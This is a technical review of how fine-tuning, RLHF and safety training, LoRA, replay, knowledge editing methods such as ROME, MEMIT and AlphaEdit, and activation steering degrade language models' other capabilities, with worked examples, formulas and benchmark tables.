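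A model with two weights can show how training on a new task damages performance on an old one. Its output is $w \cdot x$, and it starts at $w = (1, 1)$. On the old task the input is $(1, 1)$ and the right output is 2, which the model already gives. On the new task the input is $(1, 0)$ and the right output is 3, but the model gives 1. Gradient descent on the new example changes only the first weight, because the second input is zero, and ends at $w = (3, 1)$. The model now gives the right output on the new task, but its output on the old task has changed from 2 to 4.

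The weights $(3, -1)$ would give the right answer on both examples. Training stops at $(3, 1)$ instead, because the loss on the new example is already zero there and so is the gradient. If the training data included the old example, gradient descent would reach $(3, -1)$.

A real model usually has enough capacity for both tasks, but not always. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on mostly English text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, as long as training penalized changes to its English predictions, but one that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) likewise finds that, at a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning does more damage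 to models with longer pretraining. Developers now train many small models on far more text than they used to, so results from older models may understate the problem.

Even correct training answers can cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simplified classifier in which several outputs are correct but the demonstrations favour one style. Fitting that style shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers, which earlier tasks also depend on.

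### The alignment tax

The best-known early measurement of capability loss from fine-tuning comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI turned its 2020 model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT by training it on demonstrations by contractors and then applying RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO). People strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but its scores on several public benchmarks fell, a drop the researchers called an "alignment tax".

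They reduced it by mixing the original kind of training text back in. The modified objective adds a term that rewards the model for predicting pretraining text well:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\,[\log P_{\Phi}(x)]$$

These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
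|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and simple arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

After plain PPO, the model kept only two-thirds of its translation score. Adding pretraining text to the training raised that to 92%, and raters liked the model's answers about as much as before.

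A heavier KL penalty worked much less well. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its default on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the SQuADv2 and DROP scores still didn't recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is consistent with the penalty applying only to the kinds of prompt used in training.

### What safety training costs reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of training such a model to refuse harmful requests. They fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, for five passes over 1,000 examples. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning.

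| s1.1-32B | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The average covers competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of 500 mathematics problems. On the 500 problems alone, DirectRefusal cut accuracy from 91.6% to 48.8%, a drop too large to be noise. The model probably learned the short reasoning along with the refusals.

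SafeChain lowered accuracy less, but it also improved safety much less, so these figures can't show which dataset loses less accuracy for a given gain in safety. The same problem affects the smallest accuracy loss in the paper. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science questions by one point, but it reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable in the pipeline they studied, but later results make that look too pessimistic. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) trains on refusals with LoRA and reports safety comparable to full fine-tuning, with reasoning close to the original model's. Rank-one updates were enough. According to the paper, LoRA works best when the new behaviour is simple enough to learn with a low-rank change and the ability to be preserved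 is too complex for one. This matters for steering because refusal is also a common target for steering vectors.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of the damage to the training text. SFT makes the model imitate every token of a response it didn't write, which disturbs its general reasoning, although only a few of those tokens determine whether it refuses. The paper's method concentrates the updates on those tokens and improves the trade-off between safety and reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) pursues the same goal with a short SFT stage followed by reinforcement learning on automatically checkable rewards. It defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model, or zero if performance holds steady or improves. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that researchers should measure safety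 and usefulness together and shouldn't assume that improving one must reduce the other.

### Does LoRA forget less?

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, and others used question-and-answer pairs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They measured learning with GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and forgetting with the average score on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande.

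After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.545 on the three forgetting tests and the rank-256 LoRA model averaged 0.617, where a higher score means less forgetting. The LoRA model also learned less, scoring 0.224 on HumanEval against 0.263 for full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the two methods scored nearly the same on the forgetting tests (0.613 for full fine-tuning and 0.616 for LoRA), but full fine-tuning reached 0.293 on GSM8K and LoRA reached 0.203.

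The title therefore describes the averages better than it does the trade-off. When Biderman and colleagues also compared the methods at similar levels of learning, rank-256 LoRA trained on programming questions and answers matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less. For mathematical questions and answers, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. All three forgetting tests were multiple-choice, so the study shows little about damage to longer written answers.

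Several later studies support LoRA's advantage. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, so the advantage isn't only a result of learning less. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, an older model, learned several language tasks in a row and lost 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned model had the higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other ways to train a small set of weights and finds that LoRA forgot least in nine of twelve settings.

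But LoRA can also cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trains Qwen2.5 on official clinical guidelines. Full fine-tuning lowered scores on unrelated tests by 1.9 or 4.7 points, depending on the training data. In one comparison, LoRA lowered them by 6.0 points and also taught the model less. LoRA's largest losses were in instruction-following. The paper suggests that LoRA had added strong new directions to the weight matrices, nearly at right angles to the existing ones. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* calls these "intruder dimensions" and finds that at large learning rates, where there are many of them, LoRA causes more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

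Marek and colleagues also found that LoRA learned less and forgot more, in a 205-million-parameter model trained on mathematical text. But they used the same small learning rate for every method, and Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA is very sensitive to the learning rate. Limiting the rank of a change seems to help on average, but it doesn't control which inputs the change affects. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalizes changes to the directions that matter most for the old task and recovers about four percentage points that plain LoRA loses.

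### Reinforcement learning and KL divergence

The choice between SFT and reinforcement learning may matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The main explanation uses KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a starting model $P_0$ and a trained model $P$ answering the same prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P) = \sum_y P_0(y) \ln \frac{P_0(y)}{P(y)}$$

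where the sum runs over all possible answers $y$. The result is zero if the two models agree completely. It grows large when the trained model makes an answer rare that the starting model often gave. The order matters: the RLHF penalty described earlier puts the trained model first, and the two orders generally give different numbers.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A and B are both correct but differently worded, and C is wrong. Two trained models are each right 90% of the time:

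| Answer (invented probabilities) | Starting model | Trained model 1 | Trained model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| B, correct | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| C, wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For model 1, the divergence is

$$0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.75} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.15} + 0.4 \ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.20 - 0.04 + 0.55 = 0.31$$

For model 2, it is

$$0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.05} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.85} + 0.4 \ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 1.15 - 0.21 + 0.55 = 1.49$$

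Both models improved equally, but model 2 moved almost five times as far. SFT can easily produce model 2 if whoever wrote the demonstrations happened to prefer wording B. Reinforcement learning tends to produce something like model 1 because it is on-policy, meaning it trains on the model's own current answers, and it makes the successful ones more likely. Wording A was already the more common correct answer, so it stays more common.

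Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this difference explains forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and also trained a robot-control model. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. They based the reward only on whether the answer was right and used no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-off each method reached between accuracy on the new task and scores on six older benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the benchmark scores of the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed almost the same, while those of the SFT models fell, most sharply after training on mathematics.

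The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, regardless of the training method. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification task and 71% in the language models. In the toy task, no measure of weight change explained more than 58%, and measures of activation change explained 52% to 55%. If the same holds for language models, the size of a change inside the network is a mediocre predictor of the damage it does, so even a small steering vector could harm capabilities.

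Two further experiments suggest that the difference in forgetting comes from the training data rather than the algorithm. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the set of correct labels closest to the starting model's predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, they sampled answers from the model and trained it on the correct ones. This preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, whereas training on both good and bad answers from other models gave results like SFT's.

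Later evidence that KL predicts forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning forgets less, but reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) finds a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with just six data points for each combination of model and task. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that models lost more helpfulness and safety the further fine-tuning moved them in KL, and that larger models lost less.

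Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on five recent image-and-text tasks, one after another, choosing tasks that were unfamiliar to the models. Qwen3-VL-4B's average score across eleven other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 44.9 with SFT and to 53.1 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The drop with GRPO was less than half as large but still substantial. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that a model can also lose the ability to solve problems from the domain it is training on, and that replaying its earlier successful answers preserves more of that ability.

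InstructGPT's results also fit the theory poorly. Its PPO models scored below its SFT models on three of the four benchmarks above, sometimes far below. The theorem in *RL's Razor* assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. RLHF uses a graded score that can keep moving the model towards whatever raters like, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that RLHF will stay close to the starting model.

### Replay, KL penalties and weight averaging

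Replay means mixing old data into the new training, as in the two-weight example. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the effect of replay in a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. With SFT, the best solution gives the old behaviour a probability equal to the fraction of training data that is old, so without replay that probability is zero. Reinforcement learning with a suitable KL penalty keeps the old behaviour even without replay, provided that the penalty's target includes it.

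Developers often don't have the original training data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a text, and it wrote passages resembling its pretraining data. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalizing any change in its predictions on those passages. This almost eliminated forgetting on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Ordinary next-token training on a different model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than plain SFT, perhaps because the model had to learn that text as well. Replay doesn't always help much. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, making half the data general English text improved retention by only half a point in one comparison, and the model learned somewhat less of the new material.

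The prompts a KL penalty covers matter as much as its strength. Luo and colleagues prove that the KL divergence on an old task's prompts limits the loss on that task. GRPO's usual penalty covers only the new task's prompts, and in their experiments it slowed learning without reliably improving retention. Their alternative, which needs no old data, penalizes further changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Qwen3-VL-4B trained this way finished at 64.3 on the eleven benchmarks, above its starting score.

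Weight averaging requires no further training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) takes the weights from before and after RLHF and mixes them:

$$(1-m)\,\Phi_0 + m\,(\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi) = \Phi_0 + m\,\Delta\Phi$$

The right-hand side shows that this is the same scaling by $m$ that Xu and colleagues apply to LoRA and steering. Of the many methods the paper compares on OpenLLaMA-3B, this one gave the best trade-off between alignment and forgetting. Varying $m$ across layers improved the trade-off further.

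On-policy training is also possible without a reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses two copies of the model. One copy has a demonstration in its prompt. The other generates an answer without the demonstration and is then trained to match the first copy's probabilities. They report that SDFT is more accurate than SFT on new tasks and causes much less forgetting. The first copy's answers can differ from what the original model would have generated, and *Denser $\neq$ Better* (2026) derives that this mismatch causes extra forgetting, assuming that KL predicts forgetting.

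### When careful fine-tuning loses almost nothing

Joshi and colleagues suspected that many researchers had run SFT too aggressively in their comparisons. Researchers usually pick the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task, even if a lower rate would score almost as well and do far less damage to other abilities. In one tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points but kept the score on older abilities 9.27 points higher.

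Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and nine categories of older ability, including coding, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. They chose the settings that maximized the gain on the new task minus the loss on the old ones:

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | SDFT gain | SDFT loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
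| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On the first two tasks, plain SFT preserved nearly all of the model's existing capabilities and did about as well as the on-policy method. Choosing settings by the chemistry score alone would have raised that score by 2.2 points but lowered scores elsewhere by another 7.1 points. Joshi and colleagues also revisited the case where *Retaining by Doing* had found the most forgetting with SFT. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting. *RL's Razor* had also tried many settings on a smaller model, so careless tuning may not explain every reported gap.

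The bar exam is an exception. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of no more than two points, SFT's gain on the exam fell from 23.3 points to 7.3. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), models of three sizes learned a set of synthetic arithmetic problems almost perfectly through SFT at a low learning rate, but each lost about eight points of general ability. The paper's method, which limits how far the model's output probabilities drift during training, preserved more of that ability.

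A low learning rate can do more harm than a higher one if training stops early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trains Qwen3-14B-Base on worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model's IFEval score had dropped from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher learning rate and to 40.5% at a rate five times lower. Training longer at a low rate also takes more computation. Marek and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is inversely proportional to the learning rate.

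Some claims of near-perfect retention rest on narrow tests. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) changes the SFT objective for mathematics and reports that general accuracy fell only from 56.1% to 55.9%, but all four of its benchmarks are multiple-choice. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the damage from SFT appeared when the model had to write code, solutions or other free-form answers, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Raj found a similar gap with steering. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) has somewhat better evidence because its tests include written answers. It teaches Qwen3-8B an algebra language used in physics, with a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights. The model lost 2.6 points on MMLU, 1.5 on a sample of GSM8K and 0.6 on HumanEval.

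Results like these are hard for steering to beat, and they show that a fair comparison depends heavily on tuning SFT properly. Joshi and colleagues reduced the amount of tuning needed with a search that tries four settings per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam its choice was 2.7 points worse than the best.

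## What knowledge editing costs

Fine-tuning protects a model's other abilities only if the developer adds replay or a penalty, or chooses the settings carefully. Knowledge editing builds some protection into the formula for the weight change, and it is meant to change much less, often a single fact.

### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

The best-known editors first locate the weights that a model uses to recall a fact, then change those weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one of them, ROME (rank-one model editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Then they added noise to the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer, and restored the original activations one layer and token at a time to see which ones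 brought it back. Apart from activations just before the answer, the most important were those at the last token of the subject's name, where MLPs in the middle layers did most of the work. (Editing papers often call an MLP a feed-forward layer.)

ROME uses the last matrix $W$ of one such MLP as the lookup table described in the introduction. The input, or key $k$, is the MLP's internal activation at the subject's last token, averaged over texts with different openings. Gradient descent then finds an output, or value $v$, that makes the model complete the prompt with, say, "Paris". A penalty keeps its predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same sort of thing. Only then does ROME change the weights:

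$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top} C^{-1} k}$$

Without $C^{-1}$, this is the simple editing formula from the introduction. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how heavily other keys use each direction. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shifts the change away from the directions they use heavily.

ROME's formula protects common keys partly by giving unusual ones a larger shift. Suppose $k = (1, 1)$, and other keys use the first coordinate 100 times as heavily as the second, so $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An unrelated key $(1, 0)$ gets 50% of the edited key's shift under the simple formula, but 1% under ROME's. The key $(0, 1)$, which lies along the rarely used direction, gets 99% under ROME's formula instead of 50%.

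MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. ROME requires the new value to come out exactly. MEMIT relaxes this requirement, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, and looks for the best compromise between new facts and old ones:

$$\min_{\Delta} \; \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda\,\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

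$K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values, $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold a sample of existing ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the existing ones. Facts written this way are stored in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

### One edited fact and three tests

Researchers usually grade an edit on reliability (the model gives the new answer), generality (it also does so when the question is reworded) and locality (its answers to unrelated questions stay the same). Some papers call locality "specificity". For an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the tests might be:

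| Test | Prompt | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The Space Needle is located in the city of | Paris |
| Generality | To visit the Space Needle, book a flight to | Paris |
| Locality | Pike Place Market is located in the city of | Seattle |

The scoring can be lenient. On CounterFact, a widely used dataset of false statements to insert, the locality test is commonly scored as a pass if the true answer is more probable than the inserted one. If an edit cut the probability of "Seattle" after the Pike Place prompt from 90% to 2%, and "Paris" were at 1%, the edit would pass even though the model would nearly always write something else. A model whose probabilities had become arbitrary would pass about half the time.

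The main problem with locality tests is that they cover only short completions about other facts, and stricter scoring wouldn't fix that. When a model writes out a solution to an arithmetic problem, it uses the edited matrix on every token, and few of those tokens resemble anything in the test. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that GPT-2 XL lost its ability to recognize paraphrases long before MEMIT stopped working on it. The paper argues that editing studies should therefore also test ordinary language tasks.

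### Damage as edits accumulate

Two studies from January 2024 found that the damage builds up with repeated edits. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editors to three models and tested eight abilities, including arithmetic, summarization and dialogue. A single edit with KN, which changes individual neurons, reduced every score to nearly zero. With repeated ROME edits, scores fluctuated but trended downwards. After one ROME edit, 10% of the entries in the weight update exceeded 17% of the original weight; after 15 edits, 52% did. They attributed the damage to these large changes. Their remedy, RECT, cancels all but the largest relative changes. It kept over 94% of the editing performance and preserved most other abilities better than editing without it, though not sentiment analysis.

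Gupta and colleagues found that performance declined slowly as edits accumulated, then suddenly collapsed. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, broke down after 100 to 1,000 edits with ROME and about 1,400 with MEMIT. Some ROME edits destroyed the model even when applied first, and they changed the edited layer's weights about 400 times as much as a normal edit. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reworked the implementation and found that GPT-J then kept its performance over long sequences of edits, so the collapse was probably not inherent in rank-one editing.

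In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested more methods and models and concluded that most methods preserve general ability for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or the related method PMET, models output an empty string or random characters for every prompt. Larger models declined more slowly under ROME, but size made little difference under MEMIT.

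### AlphaEdit and its later tests

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced MEMIT's compromise with a constraint. They multiply the weight change by a matrix $P$, chosen so that $PK_0 = 0$. Then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 = V_0$$

and the protected keys produce exactly the same values as before, however large the edit. The directions that remain available form the null space of the protected keys.

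For example, in the two-weight model from the discussion of fine-tuning, the output for the old input $(1, 1)$ stays the same only if the weights change by a multiple of $(1, -1)$. Adding $2 \times (1, -1)$ to the starting weights $(1, 1)$ gives $(3, -1)$, the solution to both tasks, which plain gradient descent did not reach. If the output for $(0, 1)$ also had to stay the same, the weights could not change at all.

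Real models have thousands of directions, but the protected sample, 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, typically uses all of them at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the sample barely uses it (an eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ below 0.01). This makes the guarantee approximate. They report these percentages for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

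| | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

The paper's main result is an average improvement of 36.7% over earlier editors. Scores on six language tasks stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits, whereas with the older methods they approached zero by 2,000. But locality fell by more than 21 points. The guarantee covers only the sampled facts, and the sample may well leave out facts that closely resemble an edited one.

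Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main results at 2,000 edits and then tested larger numbers of edits. At 5,000 edits, reliability, generality and locality on Llama 3 8B were all 49% to 50%, about what arbitrary probabilities would produce. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Reliability had partly recovered by then, and almost fully on GPT-J, but the recovery may be an evaluation artefact. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2 and Phi-3. Gemma-2 normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which probably distorts the edit.

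Suresh and Hariharan also found incoherent text after editing, even where the scores for reliability, generality and locality matched those in the original paper. They fixed one fault in the text-generation code, but the edited models still wrote badly, and they couldn't determine whether the software or the editing was the cause. If editing was the cause, all three standard tests did not detect a serious loss of ability.

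Editing one fact at a time is harder on the model. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, did this and counted an edit as reliable only if the new answer was the model's most probable one. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit's reliability was zero at 5,000 edits on both Llama 3 and Qwen3, while MEMIT, adapted to protect earlier edits as well, still scored 87% and 85%. AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old facts because the projection is supposed to make it unnecessary. With an approximate null space, each edit leaks a little into the protected facts and the leaks add up. BetaEdit restores the penalty and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that it also covers facts already edited. It held up much better on Llama 3:

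| CounterFact edits with BetaEdit | Reliability | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 96.8 | 19.0 | 60.1 |
| 5,000 | 89.0 | 15.1 | 59.0 |
| 10,000 | 73.2 | 10.2 | 57.4 |

The unedited model scores only about 22 on this strict version of locality. After 10,000 edits it had lost more than half of that score, but its MMLU score fell by fewer than three points between the first and last rows. Locality is a poor guide to general ability in this direction too, because a model can forget many neighbouring facts and still do well on a broad multiple-choice test.

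Storing edits outside the original weights can avoid the collapse, but the edits may not carry over to reworded questions. In *MEMOIR* (2025), AlphaEdit's reliability on Llama 3 was 2% after 7,000 edits to question-and-answer facts. GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate cache and leaves the weights unchanged, still had 99% reliability and perfect locality after 15,000 edits, but it gave the new answer to only 28% of reworded questions. MEMOIR's own method, which also uses a separate memory, reached 87% reliability, 78% generality and 98% locality.

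Recent papers still treat accumulated damage as an open problem. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that existing editors either handle only simple memorization or fail to prevent degradation, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) calls AlphaEdit's projection only approximate. But adding knowledge to the weights need not cause visible damage. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains the model on stories that contain the new facts and on questions that require reasoning with them, and reports no loss on MMLU.

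### Editing a fact by steering

A fixed steering vector works poorly for changing one fact, because a vector that makes "Paris" a more likely answer to a question about the Space Needle would make it more likely after other questions too. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) introduces MEGA, which avoids this by steering only when a prompt seems to concern the edited fact.

They first examined models edited by other methods and found that attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer. MEGA therefore steers the residual stream where attention adds its output, at layers 13 to 31 of Llama 2 7B. For each edit, it collects activations that lead to the old answer and activations that lead to the new one, then fits a map from one set to the other:

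$$m(h) = Ah + b$$

*SAKE* (2025), which MEGA builds on, obtains the target activations by adding context that makes the unedited model give the new answer. The matrix $A$ makes the shift depend on the input. A scope detector measures each prompt's distance from the edit's own prompts, and the model runs unmodified if that distance exceeds a set threshold.

Cao and colleagues tested 120 edits from CounterFact and 120 from Popular, a dataset about well-known people and things. These are the Llama 2 7B results, in percent. The last column shows how often the model kept other facts about the same subject, such as who someone's mother is after an edit changes who their sibling is.

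| Method | CounterFact reliability | Generality | Locality | Popular reliability | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 81 | 91 | 99 | 53 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 83 | 94 | 98 | 41 |
| SAKE | 98 | 83 | 84 | 47 | 48 |
| MEGA | 99 | 91 | 89 | 82 | 33 |

On CounterFact, MEGA generalizes better than the weight editors but is slightly less local. On Popular, it is less reliable than ROME and MEMIT and changes more of the subject's other facts, perhaps because the detector confuses prompts about the same subject. When a prompt disputes the new answer, MEGA keeps that answer far more often than ROME does, in at least 97% of cases compared with 3% on one kind of challenge and 41% on another. The comparison probably favors MEGA, since the table uses its best layer range for each dataset, while ROME and MEMIT ran with default settings.

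MEGA's locality may come more from its detector than from steering. On Llama 2 7B, locality was 88.8% whichever part of the layer the researchers steered, even for a version that never produced the new fact. A developer could put a similar detector in front of a detachable weight change. The researchers also restored the original model after every edit and ran no general benchmark, so their results don't show whether thousands of steered edits would do less damage than thousands of weight edits.

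### Why facts and dispositions need separate comparisons

A good factual edit changes the answers to a few prompts and no others, so the usual locality test checks that replies to unrelated prompts stay the same. That test can't measure the side effects of instilling a disposition, such as greater honesty or a habit of asking clarifying questions, because the disposition should affect replies on almost any subject. An unchanged reply to an unrelated prompt may mean that the intervention has failed.

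Editors also rely on a fact having a subject. ROME takes its key from the subject's last token, and a disposition has no such token. Liu and colleagues instead took the key from the prompt's last token, which is often a common word such as "is". With this key, Llama 3 scored 49.5 on MMLU after 300 edits, compared with 60.1 when the key came from the subject, and it was useless by 2,000 edits. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements by taking the key from a phrase that describes an action. This is closer to editing a disposition, but each edit still covers only one kind of action.

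The losses are also hard to compare because editing studies report them by the number of facts edited, and steering studies report them by steering strength. If a steering vector for honesty lowered a model's MMLU score by three points, about as much as BetaEdit did between 300 and 10,000 edits, that wouldn't show that the two methods preserve capabilities equally well, because no number of rewritten facts corresponds to a given gain in honesty.

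## What activation steering costs, and why

Reported losses in capability from steering range from almost nothing to more than a quarter of a model's score on a knowledge test. Three things seem to cause most of the damage. Steering may shift activations by a large amount relative to their size, change tokens that need no change, or use a direction that also represents other concepts.

### Measuring the size of the push

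A steering strength of 2 means little on its own, because steering vectors differ in length and so do residual streams. Raj therefore reports relative strength, which divides the length of the added vector by the average length $r$ of the residual stream at the same layer:

$$\eta = \frac{\|\alpha v\|}{r}$$

Suppose a steering vector has length 5, the strength is 2 and the stream has an average length of 50. Then $\eta = 10/50 = 0.2$. At a later layer, where the stream's length might average 200, the same vector at the same strength gives $\eta = 0.05$. The stream usually gets longer with depth, as *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

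Relative strength also roughly indicates how far steering turns the stream. If the vector is at right angles to the stream, steering turns the stream by $\arctan \eta$, which is about 11 degrees for $\eta = 0.2$ and 45 degrees for $\eta = 1$. The angle matters because Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rescale the stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP step, so mainly its direction affects that step.

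Steering at a relative strength of 0.2 can cause a large change along one direction, because the whole push goes into it. If a stream of length 50 were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, its typical component along any one of them would be $50/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.8. A relative strength of 0.2 means a push of 10, which is about 13 times that. The true ratio is likely to be smaller, because real activations are far from evenly spread and a direction that separates two behaviours probably carries more than its share. Later layers may still receive a value along that direction that they rarely or never received in training.

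Damage tends to grow with relative strength. Across Raj's steered models, the rank correlation between $\eta$ and the loss in predicting ordinary text was 0.82, where 1 would mean the two always rise together. The correlation between $\eta$ and GSM8K losses was 0.57. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) also finds that MMLU scores fall as the strength of a vector for "evil" increases.

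### Unneeded shifts and shared directions

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) shows that a fixed vector can do serious harm by shifting every token, including those that need no change. MMLU scores collapsed under the best baseline settings when steering was applied to every token, and the models wrote fragments of web addresses instead of answers. The baselines did about as well on MMLU as the paper's own method when they steered only the last token of the prompt.

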